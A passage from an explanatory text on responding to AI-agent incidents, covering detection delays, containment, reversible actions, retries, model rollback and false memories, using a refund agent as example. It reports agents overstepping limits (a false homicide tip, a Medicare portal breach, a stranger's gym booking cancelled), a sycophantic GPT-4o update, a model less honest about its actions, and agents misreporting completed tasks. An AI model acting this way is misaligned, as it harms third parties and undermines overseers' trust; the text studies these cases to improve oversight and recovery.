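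On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that the model's job was to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. Anthropic itself took more than two months to discover it, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

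The other incident involved an internal OpenAI agent that was assigned to research medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a government institute, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

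| | Philadelphia tip | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | 18 July | 19 June |
| Developer finds out | After 18 September | By 12 August |
| Developer tells those affected | 7 October | 10 September |
| Delay in detecting | More than 62 days | At most 54 days |
| Delay in telling | Less than 19 days | At least 29 days |
| Total | 81 days | 83 days |

Most of Anthropic's delay was in detecting the action. OpenAI found its agent's breach sooner but waited at least four weeks to tell the agency. Better monitors would have helped in both cases, but they would not have shortened OpenAI's wait.

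According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give the agencies a detailed account. This reason has some merit, because an early warning may be wrong and cause needless work. But Services Australia didn't need a full account to start looking for the flaw in its server. It confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, 88 days after the breach, and anyone else could have used it in the meantime. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the unauthorised access and its response.

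The recipient can add to the delay. OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public and checks once a day. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office.

The direct harm was limited in both cases, but the developers' oversight did little to limit it. The false tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached the police. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence that its model read patient records or deleted data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions on real websites, and says the ones found so far had minimal impact.

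Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, and the sample is biased because undiscovered incidents have no recorded delay. Both cases happened in the developers' own tests or training, where the usual safeguards may be absent. A customer-facing service with live monitors might have shorter delays. Sometimes outsiders can't work out the delay. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the European Commission had received OpenAI's report about a hijacked German wiki but would not say when it arrived, although the law sets deadlines for such reports.

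If the refund agent made ten wrong decisions a day, a 54-day detection delay would mean 540 wrong decisions. If the shop then fixed the agent but took another 29 days to tell its customers, that number would not grow. But customers whose valid claims the agent had refused would wait that much longer for their money.

### Containment

Once an employee has confirmed that an alert is real, the shop has to stop the incident from spreading. LeadDev proposes that the agent should not launch until an on-call engineer, working alone at three in the morning, can switch off a faulty capability without releasing new software. The switch should affect only that capability, so that the agent can stop issuing refunds and still answer questions about deliveries. LeadDev also recommends rehearsing the shutdown and measuring the time between detection and shutdown in minutes.

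The response should be in proportion to the evidence. It makes sense to hold only the suspicious run at first, and to switch off the whole capability if employees confirm several related cases or one very serious one. With 109 alerts a day, a shop that switched off refunds at every alert would hardly ever issue a refund.

Stopping the model may not stop everything it has started. The agent has a credential, a digital key that the payment provider accepts as proof of permission. The shop should revoke it, so that even a forgotten copy of the agent can't issue refunds. Some systems accept a key until it expires, without checking whether the owner has revoked it. If the key lasts an hour, an agent that keeps running could handle about 417 more requests. The agent also needs its own key, because revoking one it shares with the shop's clerks would stop them from issuing refunds by hand.

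An agent can hand part of its work to sub-agents, which can have their own keys and running tasks. Halting the main agent may leave its sub-agents working, with nothing to collect or check their results. The shop can find them all only if it recorded which agent started each one.

Queued work, such as refund requests that may be waiting for the payment provider to process them, is another problem. In ordinary maintenance, engineers drain a queue by refusing new jobs and letting the waiting ones finish. During an incident, that could pay out the refunds the shop is trying to stop. If 200 requests are waiting and one in a thousand is wrong, letting them finish will probably do no harm, but if an attacker submitted half of them, the shop needs to move them all to a holding area and check them before releasing any.

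A service is easiest to contain when nobody depends on it. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity transcripts on 23 July and stopped all such evaluations the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Stopping them only delayed research, but if the shop stopped its service, customers would still expect their refunds.

### Stopping halfway

An emergency stop can itself cause damage by interrupting a task between two steps that belong together. If the shop stops the refund agent after it sends a customer £40 but before it records the refund or emails the customer, the customer may write again. A clerk who finds no record of the refund then sends another £40.

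This would affect few customers if runs are short. At 10,000 runs a day and one minute per run, about seven are in progress at any moment. If 15 seconds pass between the payment and the note, an immediate stop will catch an average of one or two customers in that gap. The shop can find them by comparing the payment provider's list with its own records, if someone knows to check.

Stopping an agent partway through a longer task can do more damage. For example, a shop might stop an agent after it has converted 20,000 of 50,000 customer records to a new format. The old software can't read the converted records and the new software can't read the others, so stopping the agent has broken a system that worked before.

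The remedy is to define safe stopping points in advance. The refund agent could stop before the payment or after the note, but never in between. When the surrounding software received the stop signal, it would block new payments and let runs that had already paid finish their notes and emails. The record-converting agent could work in small batches and keep the old copies until the end. If an attacker may be controlling the agent, letting it finish is too risky, so the shop should cut it off at once and have a separate program complete the missing notes. Correcting payments already sent is a separate job.

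The shop must then handle new requests in some other way. If a clerk needs five minutes for each, 10,000 requests take 833 hours, or about 104 clerks working eight-hour days. Few shops that have adopted an agent will still have that many clerks. Simpler software could handle some of the requests, for example by using a fixed rule that refunds anything under £20 if the customer has had no other refund that year. If this rule covered 6,000 of the daily requests, the remaining 4,000 would still need about 42 clerks, so the shop would have to make customers wait and handle the largest or most urgent claims first. The rule would pay some dishonest customers, but never more than £20 at a time, and it would treat the same request the same way every time.

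## Which actions of an AI agent can be undone?

Stopping the refund agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The shop can restore files and records exactly if somebody saved the earlier version. It can usually offset a payment or a booking at some cost, but it can't take back a message that someone has read. An operator can always truncate the agent's context, but undoing or offsetting its effects on the outside world requires a suitable tool, permission to use it and often somebody else's cooperation.

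### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* sorts an agent's actions into four classes by their effect on the world. The refund agent can take actions in all four:

| Class | Meaning | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The world stays as it was | Looking up an order |
| Exactly undoable | Another action restores the earlier state | Changing an address, if the shop kept the old one |
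| Compensable | No exact inverse exists, but a further action makes the result acceptable | Refunding £40, offset by a new £40 charge |
| Irreversible | Nothing offsets the action, or only at a prohibitive cost | Emailing one customer's home address to another |

Knowing which tool the agent used is not always enough to classify an action. *Revisable by Design* classifies a sent email as compensable, because the sender can send a correction. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026), a study of agents that repeat actions by mistake, classifies sending email as irreversible. Either can be right, depending on what the email contains. A correction is good enough if the email gave a wrong delivery date, but it can't undo the disclosure of a customer's address to a stranger.

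An action's class can also change with time. While the payment provider is still holding the £40, the shop may be able to cancel the refund exactly. Once the money has arrived, the shop has to charge the customer again, and if the customer has since closed the account, there may be no remedy. When the shop takes a long time to detect mistakes, more of them build up and fewer ways to correct them remain.

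*Revisable by Design* also defines a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's tools that fall into the first two classes. Two of the refund agent's four tools do, the ones for looking up orders and editing records, so its ratio is 0.5. From this, *Revisable by Design* infers that at least half the actions in a run would be hard to reverse, but that holds only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If the agent looks up 99 orders and issues one refund, its ratio is still 0.5, but only one of its 100 actions is hard to reverse.

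The paper's main result is that once an agent has taken a compensable action that turns out to be wrong, no planner or model can avoid the cost of compensating for it. This follows directly from the definitions. In practice, a better model may issue fewer wrong refunds, but lowering the cost of reversing one requires different tools.

### The gym waiting list

An action that looks reversible can turn out not to be, as a small incident from April 2026 illustrates. A man in Melbourne asked an agent to book his gym classes. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program through which people give a language model tasks by chat message. It got around the gym's rules and booked classes months in advance (Tidy, 2026, *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot*). The man then asked whether it could move him up the waiting list for a full class. The agent cancelled the place of the person at the top of the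 list and reported that he had moved from fourth to third.

When he asked the agent to reverse this, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

The agent could cancel a stranger's gym reservation but could not undo this by booking it again. The gym's software did not check who was cancelling, but the agent said the software's authorisation process prevented it from adding the person back. Even if it had worked, a new booking might have put the stranger at the bottom of the list. To restore the exact place, the agent would have needed a tool for adding people, permission to use it on someone else's behalf, and a record of the old position.

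The gym's staff could presumably have undone it. An action that the agent can't reverse can therefore be easy for the system's owner to reverse. The man had the agent write a security report and send it to the people responsible for the booking system, which was probably the most useful thing the agent could still do.

The main evidence for the story is the man's own account. Many readers were sceptical because he works for a company that sells AI products. Tidy reports that he has deleted his blog post about the incident and declined an interview. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) used the case to warn about agents that take shortcuts, but its statement relies on the same news report, without independent confirmation. The permission problem itself is common, since many systems let users delete things that only an administrator can restore.

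### Going back to a checkpoint

Agents that work on files are the easiest to rewind, because a program can save every version of a file. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that saves the agent's context and its working files together. It works as follows:

1. **Save.** Each time the model is about to make a decision, the system stores a checkpoint with the context *c* and the state of the files *s* at that moment.
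2. **Choose.** When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it reads a list of earlier checkpoints and picks one.
3. **Take notes.** The agent writes down what it learned from the failed attempt, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong.
4. **Restore.** The system puts back both the context and the files, and adds the notes to the context.
5. **Continue.** The agent makes new decisions from there.

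In one test, an agent had to repair a software library and then build a catalogue of image files. Six of the images were deliberately broken and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library, but ran the catalogue program with a wrong setting that overwrote the six files. An agent that carried on from there made new broken files, but they did not match the originals. An agent that started again got the originals back but lost its repairs each time, and it still hadn't met all the requirements after 26 restarts. The agent with AgentRewind returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, changed the setting and finished the task.

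Zhuang and colleagues built MettleBench, a benchmark of 82 such assignments with 5 to 12 requirements each. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of them by carrying on after each failure and 87.8% with AgentRewind. Starting again with notes from earlier attempts did better than carrying on, but worse than AgentRewind. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of tasks, the model solved 78.7% by carrying on, 70.8% by starting again and 83.1% with AgentRewind. That 4.4-point gain over carrying on is probably a better guide to ordinary work than the 25.6-point gain on MettleBench, which the team built around long tasks where one step can spoil another.

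The team also switched off parts of the system one at a time:

| Version | MettleBench tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Full AgentRewind | 87.8% |
| Files and notes, but context not restored | 65.9% |
| No rewinding, agent carries on | 62.2% |
| Context and files restored, but no notes | 51.2% |
| Context and notes, but files not restored | 43.9% |

When the system rolled back the agent's context but not the files, the agent did worse than with no rollback. Similarly, if the shop rolled back only the refund agent's context, the agent could pay twice because its context would no longer show the first payment.

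Undoing more steps than necessary wastes good work. When a user changes their mind partway through a task, *Revisable by Design* recommends returning to the point just before the earliest costly action that conflicts with the new request. In tests with simulated tools, the results were as good as those from starting again, and about a fifteenth as many steps were discarded.

The agent's notes can also mislead it after a rollback. If an agent writes "customer table converted" and the system then restores the unconverted table, the note becomes false. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates general lessons from claims about the current state. The agent must recheck any observation that depended on an action the rollback removed. This system raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks.

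AgentRewind would do little for the refund agent. It restores only the files in the agent's working folder. Zhuang and colleagues state that it can't undo network requests or calls to outside services, and the refund agent uses these to issue refunds and send emails. On MettleBench, a checking program also reported the first requirement the agent had failed after each submission. The refund agent gets no such message when it pays out on a forged receipt, so nothing prompts it to go back.

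### Compensating in reverse order

For actions outside the agent's own files, the main technique is still the saga, borrowed from databases. Suppose the refund agent exchanges the broken kettle for a model that costs £10 more. The shop's software pairs each step with a compensating action:

| Step | Action | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reserve the new kettle | Release it |
| 2 | Charge the customer £10 | Refund £10 |
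| 3 | Book a courier | Cancel the courier |

If no courier is available, the software runs the compensating actions for the completed steps in reverse order. It refunds the £10 and then releases the kettle. The order matters because later steps rely on earlier ones. If the software released the kettle first and then crashed, the customer would have paid for a kettle that somebody else could buy.

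*POLAR* describes SagaLLM, a version of the saga pattern for language models in which a model writes the compensating actions while it plans the task. Programmers therefore don't have to list every combination in advance, but a model that misunderstands a task may also misunderstand how to compensate for it.

A saga starts to compensate when a step fails. If the old kettle was never broken but all three steps succeed, the exchange stands. The shop can still use its list of compensating actions when it discovers the mistake three weeks later, but by then the courier has delivered the new kettle and the delivery can't be cancelled.

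### Testing the result before committing

A system can also check whether its actions have made things worse, and reverse them if so. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, did this with a group of agents that repair failures in cloud computing services. The system gives each state *s* a severity score:

μ(*s*) = *w*₁*A* + *w*₂*V* + *w*₃*L*,

where *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service guarantees, *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights *w* reflect how much each matters. A repair then goes through these steps:

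1. **Checkpoint.** The system records the current state and its severity.
2. **Execute.** The agent runs up to 20 commands. The system puts each change on a stack, together with the state that preceded it.
3. **Score.** The system calculates the severity again.
4. **Commit or undo.** If the severity is the same or lower, the changes stay. Otherwise, a separate undo agent works through the stack from the top, reversing the latest change first.

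In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a service starts at severity 15. The agent shuts it down, installs a faulty version and starts it again, which raises the severity to 24 and then 30. The undo agent restores the old version and the severity returns to 15. In another example, moving work off a failing machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9, so the system keeps the change. Stopping at the first rise in severity would have prevented this repair.

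STRATUS blocks any action that cannot be undone, or replaces it with one that can. For example, when the agent tries to delete a file, the system moves the file to a backup volume instead. In tests on two benchmarks, using models that are now old, STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents.

Chen and colleagues prove that the severity never visibly rises above its starting level. The proof assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which they concede is hard when outside services are involved. It also counts a rise as visible only if other agents can see it, and they cannot observe the system during a repair. Customers can, so they would have encountered the service at severity 30 during the failed update, and restoring the old version would not have undone the disruption they had already experienced.

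The refund agent would need a different score, because a wrong refund triggers no alert and breaks no service guarantee, so it would pass this test. A commit test works only if the harm appears in some measurement before the decision to commit, and the shop may not learn about a forged receipt for weeks.

### Planning the way back before acting

If the shop can't tell quickly whether an action was wrong, it can at least find out beforehand whether it could reverse it. *POLAR*, published in October 2026, does this for each tool call that would change something. It relies on a catalogue, written by a person, of how each tool's effects can be reversed. The program takes the proposed call and the current state of the database, looks for a sequence of actions that would lead back, and gives each step in that sequence a score between 0 and 1:

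| Type of step | Score |
|---|---|
| An exact inverse exists | The author's confidence in the entry, *w* |
| An inverse exists under some condition | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| A compensating action exists | *w* × (1 − the share lost) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The effect leaves the system | 0 |

The sequence's score is the lowest score among its steps. If the score is below 0.80, or no sequence exists, the program blocks the call and names the step responsible.

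Suppose the shop's catalogue lists a new charge as the way to compensate for a refund, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.3 for disputes and fees. The refund's score is 0.95 × 0.7, or 0.665, which is too low, so the program would block every refund. It would also block every email, because emails score 0. The refund agent could still look up orders and write notes, but it could no longer refund customers or email them.

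The test results show a similar problem. The team tried six models on simulated airline, retail and telephone customer service, and average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service area. A small Qwen model rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while a larger one fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks and got worse in all three areas. Blocking harmful actions may account for some of the lost points, but the scores measure completed tasks, not how much harm the blocks prevented.

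The program can also ask the user to confirm a call instead of blocking it, although the paper gives no verified comparison for this mode. In a refund service, the user is the customer who wants the money and will say yes, so an employee would have to confirm the call instead.

An action with a high score may still be impossible to undo. *POLAR* calls the recovery sequence a hypothesis, because the catalogue may be wrong and the program does not simulate the complete state after the action. In the gym case, a catalogue that listed "book" as the inverse of "cancel" would have given the cancellation a high score unless whoever wrote it had also considered who was allowed to book for whom.

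### What can go wrong on the second attempt

A conventional program that restarts from a checkpoint normally sends the same request again. If it saved a reference number for a payment, it reuses that number, and the bank recognises the duplicate. *ACRFence* (2026) describes how this safeguard can fail with an agent. The agent makes a payment, something fails, and its software restores the checkpoint from just before the payment. The agent tries again with a different reference number, so the bank accepts a second payment. Setting the model's temperature to zero doesn't reliably prevent this.

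An agent restored from a checkpoint may also make a different decision the second time. Suppose a shop's software crashes just after the agent has refunded a customer £40, and restores a checkpoint from before that decision. The agent may now refuse the refund, and the shop's records would then show a refusal even though the customer has the money. Both decisions could be correct if, for example, the crash happened at 11:58 p.m. and the agent reconsidered the request after the return period ended at midnight.

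Retries are dangerous even without a rollback. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests recovery separately from ordinary competence, gives the example of a payment provider that completes a charge, but its reply gets lost. The agent sees only a timeout and can't tell whether the charge went through. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) points out that the usual advice to agents, to reflect on a failure and try again, helps when the agent reasoned badly, but repeats the action if the first attempt succeeded without the agent knowing.

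The obvious precaution is to check before retrying. Li tested how well this works by giving nine recent models tasks in six simulated services, including billing and email, and making some of their requests fail. The instructions told the models to perform each action exactly once. The strongest models did very well in one situation and badly in the others:

| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicated action |
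|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way when the agent checked | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of a request that is still on its way. For example, a refund request that times out at noon may have been lost, or it may be waiting in a queue and go through at 12:30. Until 12:30, every check shows no refund in either case. To guarantee that the customer is paid by 12:10 if the request was lost, the agent must send it again. Because the agent can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend a request that is in the queue, and the customer will be paid twice, £80 in total. Waiting longer helps only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay, which few do.

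The solution is an idempotency key, a label that makes a repeated request take effect only once. (An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) For the shop, it would work as follows:

1. Before the first attempt, the shop's software creates a key such as "refund-5120-kettle" and stores it.
2. The software sends the key with the refund request.
3. The payment provider pays the £40 and saves the key along with the result.
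4. If another request arrives with the same key, the provider returns the saved result without paying again.

This works only while the provider keeps the key. During that time, it doesn't matter how late the first request arrives, because whichever request the provider handles second has no effect.

In Li's tests, offering agents keys for every action that changed something cut the share of runs with duplicate actions from 28% to 4%. The agents used keys in 98% of the runs. In every remaining duplicate, the agent had either left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. A model that writes its own keys can therefore repeat the mistake that *ACRFence* describes. Ordinary software should create the key and store it where a rollback of the agent's context can't remove it. When software attached the keys, agents performed each required action exactly once in 99% of runs.

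Li's simulated billing service follows the payment company Stripe and rejects a repeated key if the details of the request have changed. If the refund agent decides on £36 the second time instead of £40, the provider refuses the request, and an employee can look into it. The key doesn't help if the agent refuses the refund the second time, because it then sends no request. To prevent the agent from contradicting its first decision in this way, the software has to tell the restored agent which outside actions have already happened.

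The agent's own report is a poor way to find duplicated actions, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one. The payment provider's statement is much more reliable.

Repeated actions are also only part of the problem. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied agents that write short programs to make several changes at once, in cases where the program failed partway through the changes. It estimates that the agents' attempts to recover did harm in 24.6% of these cases. About two-thirds of the harmful recoveries repeated an action. The rest deleted the user's data or did something new and wrong, such as ordering a different product. A check for repeated calls found only 41% of the harm. The apps were simulated, but the failures arose naturally in the agents' own code, so they are good evidence that recovery goes wrong even without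 planted faults.

### Undoing work that others have built on

Reversing a change can damage later work that depends on it. Suppose the refund agent marks a broken, returned kettle as fit for sale and adds it to the stock. Another customer buys it the next day. If the shop subtracts one from the stock, the count may be correct, but the customer is still waiting for a broken kettle. The shop also has to cancel or replace that order, then correct any email or courier booking that followed.

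Undoing an agent's action can also erase later edits. If the agent changes a customer's address by mistake on Monday and the customer enters a new one on Tuesday, restoring Sunday's address would erase the customer's correction. A simple safeguard is to restore the old value only if the current value is still the one the agent wrote, and otherwise to leave the record for an employee. This protects a single field, but it would not detect the sale of the kettle, which is recorded elsewhere.

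Undo commands in coding tools have sometimes reversed too much and sometimes too little. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) describes a person who used Aider's undo command to remove a bad edit and lost their own unsaved changes with it. In Kilo Code, the revert command removed the main agent's edits but kept those of its sub-agents, leaving the code in a state no one had intended. *ACRFence* lists reports that undo in Cursor reversed the work of unrelated agents.

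STRATUS avoids such conflicts by letting only one agent make changes at a time. That is practical for a repair of 20 commands, but the shop can't stop taking kettle orders for the three weeks it takes to discover a forged receipt. Its employees therefore have to trace what happened during that time.

### How well undo works in practice

Hapuarachchi examined public evidence about recovery in 50 systems up to November 2026. Of these, 38 were programs that people use to run agents, mostly for coding, and 12 were research systems. The search found 128 reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work:

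| Recovery feature | Reports | Full recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 27 | 1 |
| Rollback or undo | 15 | 1 |
| Logs used to repair the run | 25 | 7 |
| All features, including others | 128 | 19 |

Of the other 109 attempts, 54 led to a partial recovery, 45 failed and 10 had an unclear outcome. Logs were the only type of feature with no outright failures, because they let the user work out what had happened and repair the damage by hand.

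These figures are not failure rates, because most of the reports come from pages where users complain about software, and few people write in to say that undo worked. Language models also did the initial classification, though Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The survey is better evidence of which features exist. None of the 38 programs could compensate for an agent's effects on outside systems. Three of the research systems had tested such compensation on benchmarks, but nobody had publicly reported using it in real work.

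Research on agents with lasting memory has the same gap. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, 269 of the 435 works dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 offered any rollback. Those 27 cover three different abilities: restoring a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues consider the last the rarest and most important. Many agents that act on false information therefore leave no list of the decisions an operator would need to correct.

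### Does reversing the action repair the harm?

The definition of a reversible action compares the system's state before the action with its state after the undo, so it covers only what the system records. Suppose the exchange goes wrong and the shop charges a customer £900 instead of £10 on the last day of the month, then refunds the full amount four days later. The shop's accounts balance, but in the meantime the customer's rent payment has bounced, the bank has charged a fee and the landlord has sent a warning. None of this appears in the shop's database, so a test comparing the two states would show a perfect recovery.

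Li's scoring partly accounts for this by counting every duplicated action, even if the agent later reversed it, because "a refunded double charge was still charged". Benchmarks that look only at the final state would treat a reversed duplicate the same as no duplicate.

Whether a reversal helps the person affected also depends on when it happens. The stranger would probably have lost nothing if the gym had put them back at the top of the waiting list within an hour. After the class, restoring their position would have been pointless, and a free place in the next class would have helped more. Compensation can therefore be a better remedy than an exact reversal, even if it doesn't resemble the original action.

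Reversing an action can sometimes cause harm. A customer who received £40 by mistake may have spent it in good faith, and an unexpected charge three weeks later could push them into debt. Because the shop made the mistake, it may be fairer, and often cheaper, to let the customer keep the money. If the customer forged the receipt, the shop has much better reason to demand the money back, but it needs evidence of the forgery as well as a working payment tool.

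A leaked address is even harder to undo. The shop can ask the recipient to delete the email, but it can't check that they did or make them forget what they read. It can warn the person whose address was leaked, who may want to take precautions that no tool call could provide. It should also ask other affected customers how the mistake harmed them, because only they know about consequences such as the bounced rent payment.

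## Does going back to an earlier model repair the service?

Correcting the wrong refunds doesn't fix the agent that issued them. The usual repair is to restore the version that worked before. This succeeds if a recent change introduced the fault and the shop also restores everything else that changed at the same time. It fails if the earlier version had the same fault, or if the fault is in something the rollback doesn't change, such as the agent's memory.

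### What a version consists of

The model is only one part of the refund agent. At least eight parts affect its decisions, and each can change separately:

| Part | A change that could alter refunds |
|---|---|
| Weights | The vendor updates the model |
| Instructions | An employee adds "keep replies short" |
| Settings, such as temperature and the amount of reasoning | The shop shortens reasoning to save money |
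| Tools | The payment tool starts reporting pence instead of pounds |
| Search index | Someone uploads a new returns policy |
| Memory | The agent stores a false rule |
| Filters, which block some inputs and outputs | An engineer loosens a threshold |
| Serving software, which runs the model | The host installs an upgrade |

If all eight parts changed between March and June, there are 2⁸, or 256, ways to combine the old and new versions. The shop has used two of them, all old and all new. Restoring only March's weights creates one of the other 254. It may work well, but nobody has tested it.

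Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, got worse in spring 2026 although the models' weights had not changed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
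| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

Going back to an earlier model would not have fixed any of these problems. Anthropic added the length instruction while preparing for Claude Opus 4.7, but the instruction also lowered the scores of Opus 4.6, so a customer who switched back to Opus 4.6 would still have been affected.

The three changes affected different users at different times, which made the decline look broad and inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first neither its evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults. The memory bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to the display hid it in most of the sessions where employees might have noticed it. Meanwhile, Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions. Anthropic has since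 promised to have more employees use the same build as customers and to test every change to the instructions on each model separately.

A fault in the serving software can have the same effect. Willison's *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* quotes Anthropic's report that an upgrade in August 2025 made some of Claude Opus 4.1's answers worse for 56.5 hours. Anthropic fixed this by rolling back the upgrade. A record containing only the model's name would have shown no change.

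### Measuring a known-good version

A version is known to be good only if somebody has recorded the combination of all these parts, measured how it behaves and accepted the result. Without the measurement, the shop can't tell whether an older version worked well. The shop also needs enough test runs to distinguish a real change in behaviour from chance variation.

Suppose the accepted version makes a wrong decision in 1% of difficult test cases, and the shop wants to notice if a new version makes twice as many. With 200 runs of each, it should expect about two errors from the old version and four from the new one. Chance alone often produces a difference that small. In about a quarter of such comparisons, the new version would make no more errors than the old one, despite being worse.

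For a comparison with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the rise, the number of runs needed for each version is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ is the old error rate and *p*₂ the new one. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 sets the chance of catching a real change. For 1% and 2%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each version. The formula assumes independent runs, so repeating the same few complaints doesn't count in full. Giving both versions the same set of complaints usually reduces the number needed, because a hard case then counts against both.

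Detecting an increase in rarer errors takes far more runs. To notice a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, the shop would need about 23,500 runs of each version, more than two days of its normal traffic.

The same arithmetic helps explain how a careful company can miss a decline. Anthropic tested the length instruction for several weeks without finding a problem. Later, one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. If a model's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, a comparison needs about 3,800 runs per version to detect the change reliably, and one with 500 runs would usually miss it. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its tests, so too few runs may not be the reason it missed the drop.

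### The GPT-4o withdrawal of April 2025

A baseline covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to measure. OpenAI learned this in April 2025, when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

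OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and making high-scoring answers more likely. The update included newer data, changes to memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

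Suppose, for example, that the main signal takes two points off a flattering answer and user ratings add three. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the answer loses 1.5 points overall. If the two signals have equal weight, it gains half a point, and training starts to encourage flattery.

OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did a trial of the new version with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the trial users seemed to like it. The trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval OpenAI had just trained the model to seek.

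The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem, and late that night it changed the model's instructions, which removed much of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback worked because OpenAI still had that version and ran every copy of the model itself, but OpenAI could not withdraw the advice that people had already received.

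OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, could block a launch even if the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try updates early and announce even subtle changes.

OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns fits that policy (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It ‘Regressed’ on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the model had become less honest about which actions it had taken and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in an agent that issues refunds. OpenAI caught them before launch, so it had nothing to roll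 back.

### False entries in memory

If the refund agent has stored the sentence "gold members need no receipt", changing the model doesn't help, because the replacement model reads the same sentence.

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how often false memories survive and how well agents can remove them. It ran 310 cases on each of 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model. In one example, a supplier's document contains payment details that are valid only until 30 June. The agent stores the details without the date, and in July it pays an invoice into an obsolete account.

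The false information stayed in memory in 84.2% of all runs. When then asked to clean up their memory, the agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases. A repair counted only if the agent removed or neutralised the false content and kept every genuine memory it needed. Replacing an agent program's built-in memory with another system changed the repair rate by up to 41.3 percentage points. A language model did most of the scoring, and it agreed with human reviewers about 91% of the time.

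Deleting the original sentence may not be enough. After waiving a receipt, the agent might have noted that customer 88 is trustworthy, and that note would go on influencing refunds. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, describe a way to find such consequences:

1. **Record.** While the agent works, its software logs which memories, messages and tool results each conclusion relied on.
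2. **Trace.** Once somebody has identified a false memory, the program follows these links forward. A later event counts as affected only if a recorded link leads to it.
3. **Check for other support.** The program keeps a conclusion that also rests on an unaffected source.
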